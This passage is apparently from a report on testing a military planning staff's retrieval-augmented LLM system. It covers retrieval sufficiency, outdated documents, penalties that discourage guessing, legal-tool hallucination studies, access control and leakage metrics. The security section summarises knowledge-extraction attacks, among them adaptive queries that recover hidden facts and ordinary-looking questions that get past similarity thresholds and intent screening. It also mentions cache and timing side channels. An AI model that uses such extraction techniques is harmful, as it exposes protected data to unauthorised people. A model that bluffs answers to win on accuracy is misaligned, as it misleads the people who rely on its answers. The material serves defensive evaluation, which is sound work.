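Joren and colleagues deliberately count context as sufficient even if the answer in it is wrong. By their definition, page 63 without the amendment is sufficient, because "four hours" is a plausible answer. An automatic check would probably approve it, and the developer would then blame the LLM for an error caused by the retriever. A planning staff needs a stricter definition, under which passages are sufficient only if they contain everything needed for the right answer under the order in force.

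### Where the wrong answers come from

With this stricter definition, a developer can split the wrong answers by their origin. *P* stands for a share of the questions, and the vertical bar means "given that the passages are":

*P*(wrong) = *P*(sufficient) × *P*(wrong | sufficient) + *P*(insufficient) × *P*(wrong | insufficient)

Suppose the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer 92% of questions. The LLM gives a wrong answer to 3% of those questions and to 40% of the rest. The table shows the overall rate of wrong answers and three ways to reduce it.

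| Change | Calculation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.40 | 6.0% |
| LLM's error rate with sufficient passages falls from 3% to 1% | 0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.40 | 4.1% |
| Share of questions with sufficient passages rises from 92% to 97% | 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.40 | 4.1% |
| LLM's error rate with insufficient passages falls from 40% to 17% | 0.92 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.17 | 4.1% |

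More than half of the wrong answers come from the 8% of questions with insufficient passages. The overall rate of wrong answers is 6%. A perfect LLM on the other 92% of questions would reduce it to 3.2%, and a perfect retriever would reduce it to 3%. A developer who has measured only the overall rate may spend months looking for a better model when a change to the retriever would reduce wrong answers by as much.

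The three changes have the same effect, so the choice depends on which is easiest. Reducing the LLM's error rate from 3% to 1% means eliminating two-thirds of its mistakes on passages that already contain the answer. Raising sufficiency to 97% means fixing five of every eight retrieval failures, which may be easier if most of the failures have one cause, such as amendments that don't name what they amend.

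Making the LLM decline more often is difficult. Joren and colleagues trained the small model Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to some questions with insufficient context. On one test, the share of questions it declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%. A separate check could block answers when the passages are insufficient, but Joren and colleagues consider this too blunt for general questions, many of which models answer correctly anyway. The planning system would lose fewer correct answers, because a new order wouldn't be in the LLM's training data, but the check would have to use the stricter definition.

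Fixing one part of the system can also make another part worse. Suppose the developer raises sufficiency to 97% by returning 20 passages instead of five, but the extra passages confuse the LLM, and its error rate with sufficient passages rises from 3% to 5%. The overall error rate then returns to about 6%. The developer therefore has to measure all the terms again after each change.

The best LLM may also depend on the retriever. In Joren and colleagues' test, where 54.8% of questions had sufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on about 18% of all questions and GPT-4o on about 14%. If 92% had sufficient context, and each model's error rates with and without sufficient context stayed the same, Claude would be wrong on about 6% and GPT-4o on about 13%. This example is only an illustration, not a reason to prefer Claude, because Claude's low error rate with sufficient context is based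 on only two wrong answers.

To fill in the formula, the tester has to save the passages retrieved for every answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sorts each failure into one of three groups: the answer was missing from the passages, the model didn't use it, or the judge made a mistake. In pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer questions whose answers were in the passages. A developer who assumed that every "I don't know" meant missing passages would have tried to fix the retriever in these cases instead of the model's use of the passages.

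### Out-of-date documents

If nobody has loaded the amendment into the store, recall is still perfect, because it counts only the relevant passages in the store. UCA 4 doesn't apply, since it covers only records that exist. Context recall does fall, but only if the tester wrote the reference answer from the order in force and not from the store. The most direct test is to compare a list of all documents in force with the contents of the store.

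The opposite problem is a store that keeps old versions alongside new ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a standard system receives a question about one version of the software Node.js and retrieves passages from three. *VersionRAG* records how the versions relate and searches accordingly, which raised accuracy from 58% to 90% on its own test set.

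An LLM can't be relied on to notice that a passage is out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly without documents, then asked those questions again with one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned its correct answer on 74 of 83 medical questions.

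Telling the models to follow the document raised the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen. The planning system gives its LLM a similar instruction, to answer only from the passages. Its LLM also has no earlier knowledge of the order that could conflict with an old figure.

A common remedy is to show the LLM the dates. *HoH* (2025) put the current date in the prompt, gave each document's last modification time and told the model to prefer the newest information. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone changed the answers only slightly. They used 50 old documents and asked each question as of two dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. If the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending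 on the format. Smaller models improved less.

For the planning system, this suggests marking page 63 with the amendment's number and the time paragraph 3b stopped applying. The LLM could then decline to answer even if the retriever missed the amendment. Ranking newer documents higher would be risky because most of the order is older than its amendments and still in force.

A developer can measure the harm from old document versions by asking the same questions twice, once with the full document store and once with only current documents. *ContextNest* (2026) uses this design with 30 questions, each about a fact that differs between an old version and the current one. Tests that use deliberately altered documents belong with security.

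### Incomplete relevance labels

Recall also depends on which passages someone has judged relevant. Bacellar proves that a retriever can have a recall of 1 yet almost never return the document that replaces the one it found. This can happen when "relevant" means similar to the question, as in the lodash example, where the original warning is similar to the question but the release note isn't.

The same thing happens if the person labelling the test questions finds page 63 and stops reading. Suppose the retriever misses the amendment for 6 of 40 questions, a miss rate of 15%. If the labels leave out the amendment for four of those six, the tester counts only two misses and reports 5%. Such gaps are especially likely if the labeller uses the system's own search to look for passages, because the labeller then misses the same amendments as the retriever.

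Bacellar's alternative metric requires the system to find the right answer and, whenever it returns a document that has been replaced, to also return a document that replaces it. Ordinary vector search met both conditions for 27.0% of questions about security warnings, 17.2% about overruled court decisions and 6.4% about drug records. A two-stage search, which first finds a similar document and then looks for later ones on the same subject, reached 97.5%, 92.6% and 77.4% respectively. Bacellar designed both the metric and the search method, so these figures need independent confirmation.

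For vulnerabilities that had a patch, GPT-4o-mini wrongly said there was none in 39% of questions with ordinary search and 16% with the two-stage search.

Planning orders suit this kind of test because an amendment normally names the paragraph it changes. The tester can take each amendment, write a question whose answer it changes, and label both the amendment and the original paragraph as needed to answer that question. This avoids writing questions first and then searching for the relevant passages.

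## How should wrong, withheld and late answers be scored?

Even with a good retriever, a planner may get a wrong answer (UCA 8 on Schulker's list), no answer (UCAs 3 and 10) or the right answer too late (UCAs 2, 6, 9 and 14). A test that counts all of these as "not correct" treats losses of very different sizes as equal.

### Faithfulness and correctness

Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Answer correctness is how well the answer agrees with a reference answer known to be right. Gan and colleagues, in their survey, also distinguish the two by what the answer is compared with.

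The table shows four possible outcomes for the bridge question, to which the correct answer is six hours.

| Passages the LLM received | Answer | Faithful | Correct | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 63 and the amendment | Six hours | Yes | Yes | No fault |
| Page 63 only | Four hours | Yes | No | Retriever |
| Page 63 and the amendment | Four hours | No | No | LLM |
| Page 63 only | Six hours | No | Yes | Retriever and LLM |

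The answer in the second row has a faithfulness of 100% but sends the column to the river two hours early. A developer who reports only faithfulness would count it as a success. The answer in the last row is a lucky guess, which a test of correctness alone would miss. The developer therefore needs to measure correctness to tell whether UCA 8 is under control, and faithfulness to tell which component to repair.

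Older metrics compare the wording of an answer with the reference. Exact match, as Gan and colleagues describe it, gives 1 if the two texts are the same after standardizing capitals, punctuation and number formats, and 0 otherwise. It would give 0 to "six hours after the start" if the reference were "six hours". BERTScore compares vectors that represent the words' meanings, so it tolerates a paraphrase, but it could also give a high score to "four hours" when the reference is "six hours", because the two probably have very similar vectors.

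RAGAS, a set of metrics for RAG systems from 2023, uses a language model instead. The model splits the answer into separate claims and decides for each one whether the passages support it:

faithfulness = (claims that the passages support) / (claims in the answer)

Suppose the LLM answers from page 63 that the engineers will build the bridge, that it opens at four hours, and that it can carry tanks. If page 63 supports the first two claims but doesn't mention tanks, the faithfulness is 2/3. A tester can compute correctness the same way by checking the claims against a reference answer instead of the passages, but then has to count missing claims as well as wrong ones. Many tests don't split the answer into claims and instead have a language model grade the whole answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists ten widely used benchmarks, four of which use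 language models for grading.

Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are right can be too lenient for safety. An answer with nine right claims and a wrong opening time scores 90%, but the column still leaves too early. A stricter rule counts an answer as wrong if any claim in it is wrong. Longer answers score worse under this rule. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims is wrong about 10% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 33% of the time. This seems fair, since the planner also has more to check in a longer answer.

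### Errors of automatic judges

A language model that grades answers can pass a wrong one or reject a right one. Let *w* be the true share of wrong answers, *s* the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of right answers that it also rejects. Then

reported share of wrong answers = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

In Joren and colleagues' study of sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro disagreed with human labels on 7% of difficult examples. It was judging passages, not answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a judge of answers would err. Suppose such a judge rejects 7% of right answers and accepts 7% of wrong ones. A system with 10% wrong answers would then appear to have 15.6%, and a system with 2% would appear to have 8.7%. The first makes five times as many errors as the second but would look less than twice as bad. Nearly four in five of the second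 system's rejected answers would be right.

The tester can correct for this after measuring the judge:

*w* = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to grade a sample of the same answers, including some that the judge passed. A good system gives few wrong answers to learn from, so the tester can create some, for instance by changing "six" to "four" in correct answers.

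The two mistakes also have different consequences. Rejecting a right answer wastes a few minutes of a tester's time, while passing a wrong one may hide a fault that later reaches planners. Kalai and colleagues warn of the second mistake, where a language model grades a confident bluff as correct. Even a very capable judge will pass "four hours" if its reference answer comes from page 63.

### A field test of legal research tools

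Law firms already use RAG systems to answer questions from long documents that later documents can overrule. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its RAG tool Lexis+ AI, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said RAG reduced hallucinations in a Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims between March and May 2024. They put together 202 questions: 80 on general legal research, 70 that depended on the time or the jurisdiction, 22 with a false premise and 30 on simple facts. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones that the tools were already known to fail.

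Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand because they considered the tools unsuitable for checking their own answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it, and as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations. Incomplete answers were either refusals or correct answers without citations. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and leaves out the incomplete answers.

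| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4, without retrieved documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The tools that used retrieval hallucinated less often, but still far more than the near-zero rates advertised.

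Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI is much more useful. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, avoided many errors by not giving a full answer. Its full answers were wrong about twice as often as those from Lexis+ AI. The rate of wrong answers therefore means little without the rate of withheld answers.

The study also shows that a vendor's claim can be true by one metric and false by another. A citation can link to a real case that has nothing to do with the answer. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that another judge had decided. In reply to a trial question that was not counted in the results, it gave a standard for abortion cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The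 case it linked to was real and still valid, but the answer relied on its description of an earlier case that had been overruled. This is the same error as in the page 63 example.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software generated the text first and then removed citations to cases that carried a warning flag. If they are right, a safeguard against bad citations made doubtful claims harder to check by hiding their sources.

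Human graders also make errors. A fourth person, grading only from the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers. Grading errors could therefore explain differences of a few percentage points between tools, but the gap between 17% and 33% is harder to explain that way.

LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported critics' objection that the study's first version had tested the Practical Law tool instead of Westlaw's more advanced one. Thomson Reuters had denied the team access to the Westlaw tool three times, but gave access after the first results came out. The Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as the Practical Law tool. The study's age is a better objection, because LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West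 & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the products tested seem to be older versions.

### A newer test

*VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, is a later test of the same kind. In July 2025, the company collected answers to 200 legal research questions from ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

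Where the products gave an answer, the specialised ones scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. These figures measure how correct the answers were, so they don't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The products, questions and grading all differ from those of Magesh and colleagues, so comparing the two tests can't show how much legal tools have improved.

Vals AI counted technical failures separately from cases where a product reported that it couldn't find the right documents. Counsel Stack returned nothing four times and Midpage three times. Midpage and ChatGPT each failed to find documents eight times, and Alexi twice. A planning staff would want the same split, because a crash and a gap in the document store need different repairs. After reporting that it couldn't find the documents, ChatGPT often answered from its own knowledge and sometimes earned partial points, but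 in the planning system such an answer would be a guess.

Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, citations 40%, and style and presentation 10%. In a total like this, good citations can offset a wrong answer, so a planning staff should score correctness separately.

The choice of products limits what we can conclude about the market from the test. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication and has a business relationship with at least one that stayed. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are all missing. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores are too favourable.

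### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose an LLM has a probability *p* of guessing an answer correctly. Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing earns *p* points on average, so it is better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test graded this way, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

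"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives its first author's birthday as an example. When asked for the date three times and told to respond only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so guessing still has a higher expected score than not answering if wrong and withheld answers both score zero.

Kalai and colleagues list ten benchmarks, nine of which, including BIG-Bench Hard, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an error. They argue that developers teach models to guess by optimising them for these tests. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because the tests still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing reliable.

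That explanation is about how models come to guess. A planning staff that buys a finished model has a smaller problem with the same cause. If it chooses between systems by accuracy, it will tend to choose the one that guesses more.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model how sure it must be before it answers. If *t* is the confidence required, the scores are:

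- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer

A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns this into *p* − *t*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The model does best by answering when it is more confident than *t* and abstaining otherwise. The penalty is 1 for *t* = 0.5 and 9 for *t* = 0.9. For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.

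The table gives the total scores of two example versions of the planning system on 100 questions. System A answers every question and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. System B gets 80 right, abstains on 18 and gets 2 wrong.

| Confidence required (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80 | 78 |
| 0.56 | 1.25 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | 74 |
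| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 62 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −900 | −118 |

A wins on accuracy, the row with no penalty. The ranking flips at a penalty of 1.25, where A gains as many points from its ten extra right answers as it loses from its eight extra wrong ones. At *t* = 0.9, A scores no better than a system that declines every question. At *t* = 0.99, both systems score worse than one that declines every question, so the staff should keep reading the order.

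Under the same calculation, if the legal tools earn zero for incomplete answers and lose 9 points for each hallucinated one, Lexis+ AI scores −88 per 100 questions, Ask Practical Law AI −134 and Westlaw's tool −255. Lexis+ AI scores above zero only if the penalty is below about 3.8 points, which corresponds to a required confidence of 79%. These totals assume that a lawyer relies on every answer without checking it. They are also somewhat low, because some incomplete answers were correct and only lacked a citation.

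Stating *t* in the prompt also lets a tester ask the same questions with *t* at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and compare the results. A system that follows the instruction abstains more as *t* rises, and the share of its answers that are wrong stays below 1 − *t*. If the results don't change, the system is ignoring the instruction or can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and score that as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this in training, because rewards based only on right and wrong answers don't penalise guessing. It adds a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that states 90% loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The planner could then use the stated confidence to decide which answers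 to check, if planners pay attention to it.

### What an unanswered question costs

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks, whose users have different applications. The developer of one planning system has only one application to consider, and can use the losses from the hazard analysis to set the penalty.

A planner without an answer also loses something. Let *a* be the average cost of no answer and *c* the average cost of a wrong one, both compared with a right answer. On a scale where a right answer earns 1 and no answer earns 0,

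penalty = (*c* − *a*) / *a*

and the confidence required is *t* = 1 − *a*/*c*.

Suppose a planner who gets no answer needs ten minutes to find it in the order, and the staff lose an average of 100 minutes to each wrong answer, including harmless ones. The penalty is then (100 − 10)/10 = 9, and *t* is 0.9. Over 100 questions, the staff lose 1,000 minutes with system A and 380 with system B, of which 180 come from its 18 abstentions and 200 from its two wrong answers.

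Now suppose the staff are too busy to open the order, and a planner without an answer works from last week's figure. If this loses 60 minutes on average, the penalty falls to 0.67. The total loss is still 1,000 minutes with System A but 1,280 with B, so A is the better choice. The better system can therefore differ between a quiet week and a busy one. B is better as long as a wrong answer loses more than 2.25 times as much time as no answer.

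Minutes are a poor measure of loss if a wrong answer could lead one unit to fire on another. Stakeholders may refuse to assign a value to that loss, and they don't need to. They can set a limit on wrong answers about unit boundaries, such as one in 1,000, reject any system that exceeds it, and use the penalty only to choose among the rest. Either way, the developer should report the shares of right, wrong and withheld answers alongside the total score, because very different mixes can produce the same total.

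The penalty rule gives every abstention zero, but abstentions differ too. If the order doesn't mention the bridge, "the order does not give a time" is the right answer and should earn a full point. Magesh and colleagues made a similar exception for questions with a false premise, where a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. If the order does give the time, the tester can measure

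unnecessary abstention rate = (answerable questions that the system declined) / (answerable questions)

A blank screen (UCA 3 or UCA 10) is worse than either, because the planner doesn't know whether to wait, ask again or open the order. The tester should therefore not count blanks as abstentions.

Some answers don't fit neatly into one category. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, omitting details and asking a question in return. For example, an LLM might write that the bridge opens "between four and six hours after the start". The tester needs a rule for such cases before the test begins, and can base it on the loss by counting an answer as given if a planner could act on it. Here, a planner could send a column to arrive at four hours, and it would have to wait at the river, so the answer counts as given and wrong.

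### Late answers

If planners can wait 30 seconds, a response after 40 seconds is late, even if it is right. The average response time doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose one version of the system answers 95 of 100 questions in 4 seconds and the other five in 90 seconds. Its average is 8.3 seconds. Another version always takes 10 seconds. The first has the better average, but only the second is never late. The direct metric for UCA 14 is

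late rate = (questions without a complete answer within the limit) / (questions)

Testers often report a percentile instead. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of responses arrive, so if it is 30 seconds, one answer in 20 takes longer. If delays are independent, a planner who asks 20 questions in a morning has a 64% chance of waiting more than 30 seconds for at least one answer.

The slow answers may also be the ones that matter most. In the test by Vals AI, one question required a survey of the law in all 50 US states, and Counsel Stack timed out on it. A planner's question about every unit that crosses the river would similarly need more passages and a longer answer than a question about one bridge. Leaving timeouts out of the average would remove these cases. Timeouts belong in the late rate, which counts any question without a complete answer in time.

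For the three component delays, the tester needs separate clocks.

| UCA | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Software sends the question to the embedding model | Vector arrives |
| 6 | Retriever receives the vector | Passages arrive |
| 9 | LLM receives the prompt | LLM writes the last word |
| 14 | Planner sends the question | Complete answer appears on the screen |

The first three clocks help the developer find the cause of a delay, but they can't replace the fourth. Suppose each of the three components has a limit of 10 seconds and takes 9, and the question waits 5 seconds in a queue. The planner then waits 32 seconds, even though every component met its limit.

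The tester also can't work out the system's late rate from the late rates of its components. Suppose each of the three components is slow on 2% of questions, and one slow component is enough to exceed the limit. Then 2% of answers are late if the components are always slow on the same questions, perhaps because they share a busy server, and 6% are late if no two are ever slow on the same question. To get the true figure, the tester has to measure the full time from the planner's question to the finished answer.

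The test also has to resemble a working day. Vals AI timed the products it tested from the submission of a question to the last word of the answer, which is the right interval, but it reported averages. It also sent the questions one after another, so its times don't show what happens when 30 officers ask at once, as a planning staff probably would in the minutes after an amendment arrives.

In the overall score, a right answer that arrives after the limit should earn no more than an abstention, because the planner has already had to do without it. A late wrong answer should keep its penalty unless the tester is sure that nobody will use it. If five of system B's 80 right answers are late, its total at *t* = 0.9 falls from 62 to 57.

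A safeguard can then lose more points than it gains. A second LLM that checks every answer might stop one of B's two wrong answers, which gains 9 points. If the check also delays another ten right answers past the time limit, it loses 10 points. The developer would see this only by measuring errors and delays in the same run.

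## What measures leaks and unauthorised access?

In January 2024, Schulker found a gap in security metrics. Four of the 17 behaviours fall into that gap: the LLM gives information it is not meant to share (UCA 11), the system gives access to unauthorised people (UCA 13), and the remote interface fails to pass on questions (UCA 12) or answers (UCA 15).

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems, of which three appeared in 2023 and 51 in 2024. Of these papers, 56% were mainly about attacks and 36% mainly about protection. Very few tested a live system, only 24% discussed practical matters such as computing costs, and most took their test data from general question-answering benchmarks. Work on securing stored documents dealt mostly with personal data reaching the system's users, and much less with colleagues seeing documents they aren't authorised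 to see, which is the more pressing problem for a planning staff.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers that each tested a protection for RAG systems. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or an attacker. An improvement was reported in 108, but 76 allowed the attacker one query or none, and only 11 let the attacker adapt later queries to earlier answers. Most researchers were also testing their own defences, so the reported results are probably too favourable.

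None of the survey's metric groups covers an interface that loses messages, so measuring UCA 12 and UCA 15 still depends on ordinary software logs.

Liu and colleagues grouped the papers by what they measured because "protection" can mean quite different things. A planning system needs separate tests for three properties:

| Property | What the tester checks | Main metric | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
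| Access control | Whether each user can reach only the documents on that user's permission list | Share of forbidden documents that get through | UCA 13, part of UCA 11 |
| Leakage | How much protected information comes out in answers | Disclosure rate | UCA 11 |
| Integrity of the store | Whether tampered documents change the answers | Share of right answers that become wrong | Causes of UCA 4, 5 and 8 |

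### Access control

Suppose a logistics officer may read the supply annex of an order but not the intelligence annex. The permission list settles this for every role and document, so each combination has a right answer that doesn't depend on how anyone words a question. With six roles and 500 passages, there are 3,000 combinations, and a program can test them all. It logs in under each role and searches with each passage's own text, which would normally put that passage first. The tester then calculates

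unauthorised retrieval rate = (forbidden combinations in which the passage came back) / (forbidden combinations)

false denial rate = (permitted combinations in which the permission check blocked the passage) / (permitted combinations)

The false-denial rate shows when a system is blocking everybody. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends measuring it for AI agents, along with delays and the burden on users.

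The tester should check what the retriever returns as well as the final answer, because an LLM that receives a forbidden passage may leave the secret out of one answer and include it in the next. *Securing the Agent* (2026) found that retrieval based on relevance alone, without permission checks, leaked data between organisations sharing a system in 98% to 100% of test queries.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two common ways to control access, which are filtering passages by permission labels and keeping a separate index for each group of users. Another design searches everything and removes forbidden passages afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest to build and the weakest, because it relies on a single filter to keep forbidden passages from the model. In a 2026 test by Rohith Namboothiri, which Liu and colleagues cite,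 this design exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries, though users didn't necessarily see that text. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that even when the filter works, databases that filter results after searching can reveal protected data indirectly, for example through the time a query takes.

Checks inside the database did better. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which these checks reduced leakage between organisations from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which is a reason to test the whole permission list rather than a sample.

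An LLM is a poor substitute for such a check. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to decide which roles could see which documents and reached 85% accuracy. According to Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter did better on the same task. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that an LLM should never decide who ought to receive a document, and instead uses a fixed rule that doesn't take the user's request as input.

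A fixed rule still depends on correct labels. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 12.5% of the permission labels were missing and the software treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The models then copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. When the planning software splits an order into passages, it must therefore copy the order's label to every passage and block any passage without one.

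These are ordinary software security tests, and they are better for UCA 13 than any language model benchmark because such benchmarks don't involve the login, the permission list or the document store. Permission tests also help developers find what to repair. If one of 900 forbidden combinations gets through, the developer can repeat the search and find the wrong label, while a model's refusal rate of 99.9% doesn't identify any particular fault. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) likewise recommends working from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, such as missing input checks, so that developers can fix them before anyone exploits them.

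The tests should also cover copies of the data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that logs, monitoring systems and caches can expose sensitive data to people who never asked a question. If the planning system stores answers, a tester can have an authorised officer ask about the intelligence annex and then ask the same question from an unauthorised account. The system may return the stored answer without sending the second request to the retriever, which checks permissions.

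### Disclosure rate

Permission checks can't rule out every leak. An officer may have the right to read a passage about an enemy position but not the name of the informant mentioned in it. A licensed library has a different problem, because its subscribers may search the collection but not copy it. The tester then has to measure what comes out:

disclosure rate = (protected facts that appear in the answers) / (protected facts tested)

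Planting invented facts, such as a code word, helps because nobody can guess them. They can also show where a leak comes from. If the developer trained the LLM or the embedding model on old orders, the tester can plant facts in the training data beforehand and later ask about them with the document store disconnected. Any that appear must have come from the training data, and deleting documents from the store won't remove those facts from the model.

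Counting copied sentences misses facts that leak in different words. Liu and colleagues put 192 documents into a test system, each with three facts for an attacker to recover. Without protection, the models often copied long stretches of protected text. A filter that removed copied phrases reduced this to 0.0%, but an attacker with three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. In the planning system, a similar filter would let "the bridge opens at six hours" through if the order worded it differently.

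The attacker recovered only 3.3% of the facts with the first query. Three independent queries with that success rate would have recovered about 10%. The attacker recovered much more by using each reply to choose the next question, so a test with one query per secret would have missed most of the leaks.

### A benchmark of extraction attacks

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six ways of extracting a document store's contents through questions. They used four stores, containing medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter texts and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. They measured the retriever and the LLM separately because an attack can retrieve a great deal that the LLM then declines to repeat. For the retriever, the metric is

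retrieval extraction = (different target passages retrieved) / (all passages retrieved, including repeats)

The table gives the average over the four stores for three of the attacks, with and without a defence that discards passages below a minimum similarity to the question.

| Attacker's queries | No defence | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary-looking questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |
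| Queries adapted to what the attacker already has | 60.9% | 24.0% |

When the system had no defence, adaptive queries were over five times as effective as random text. A test with random prompts estimates what someone typing at random would get, but an adversary looks for prompts that work. Suppose a system leaks a secret on one prompt in 1,000. Its average leakage rate is 0.1%, but an adversary who finds that prompt gets the secret every time. Averages are better suited to planners' everyday questions, because planners aren't looking for faults in the system.

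The most effective of these attacks also depended on the defence. With a minimum similarity threshold, the ordinary-looking questions worked better than the adaptive queries. They also got past an LLM that screened incoming questions for bad intent and blocked most of the other attacks. A developer who tested only one kind of attack could therefore choose the wrong defence.

The metric divides by the number of passages retrieved, which the defence reduces, so it can rise even if the attacker gets fewer passages. The rise from 24.5% to 31.3% therefore doesn't mean that the defence helped the attacker. The metric also doesn't measure how much of the store the attacker obtained, so 60.9% is not the share of the store that leaked. If 100 queries return five passages each and 300 of the 500 are different target passages, the metric is 60%. Those 300 passages are 75% of a store with 400 protected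 passages but 3% of one with 10,000. A planning staff should report the share of its protected passages that an attacker obtained.

Qi and colleagues found that raising the minimum similarity to 0.5 or more stopped nearly all extraction, but normal searches then missed much of the relevant material. In the bridge example, the amendment had a similarity of 0.30 to the planner's question, so a minimum of 0.5 would have excluded it and left the planner with the old opening time.

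### Attack success rate

Most security tests report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = (successful attempts) / (attempts)

Bodea and colleagues count an attempt as a success if it makes the system reveal private content or otherwise depart from its normal policy. Sixteen of the 72 papers in their review used the success rate as a metric, and only one used a separate extraction rate. The definition is so broad that the rate means little unless the tester states the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues note that a low rate can mean the system ignored planted instructions or kept personal data secret, and a system can do one without the other.

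Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Suppose each attempt on a system has an independent 10% chance of success. One tester counts every attempt separately and reports 10%. Another makes ten attempts at each secret, counts the secret as leaked if any attempt works, and reports 65%. The system is the same in both cases, so a report has to give the number of attempts at each secret and the rule for combining them.

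A measure of leaks also has to specify what the attacker knew. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, the adaptive queries worked well only if the attacker used the same embedding model as the system, while the ordinary-looking questions worked about equally well either way. A planning staff that fears insiders should test with an attacker who knows the design, because a low rate against an uninformed outsider is weak evidence of safety against a contractor who helped build the software.

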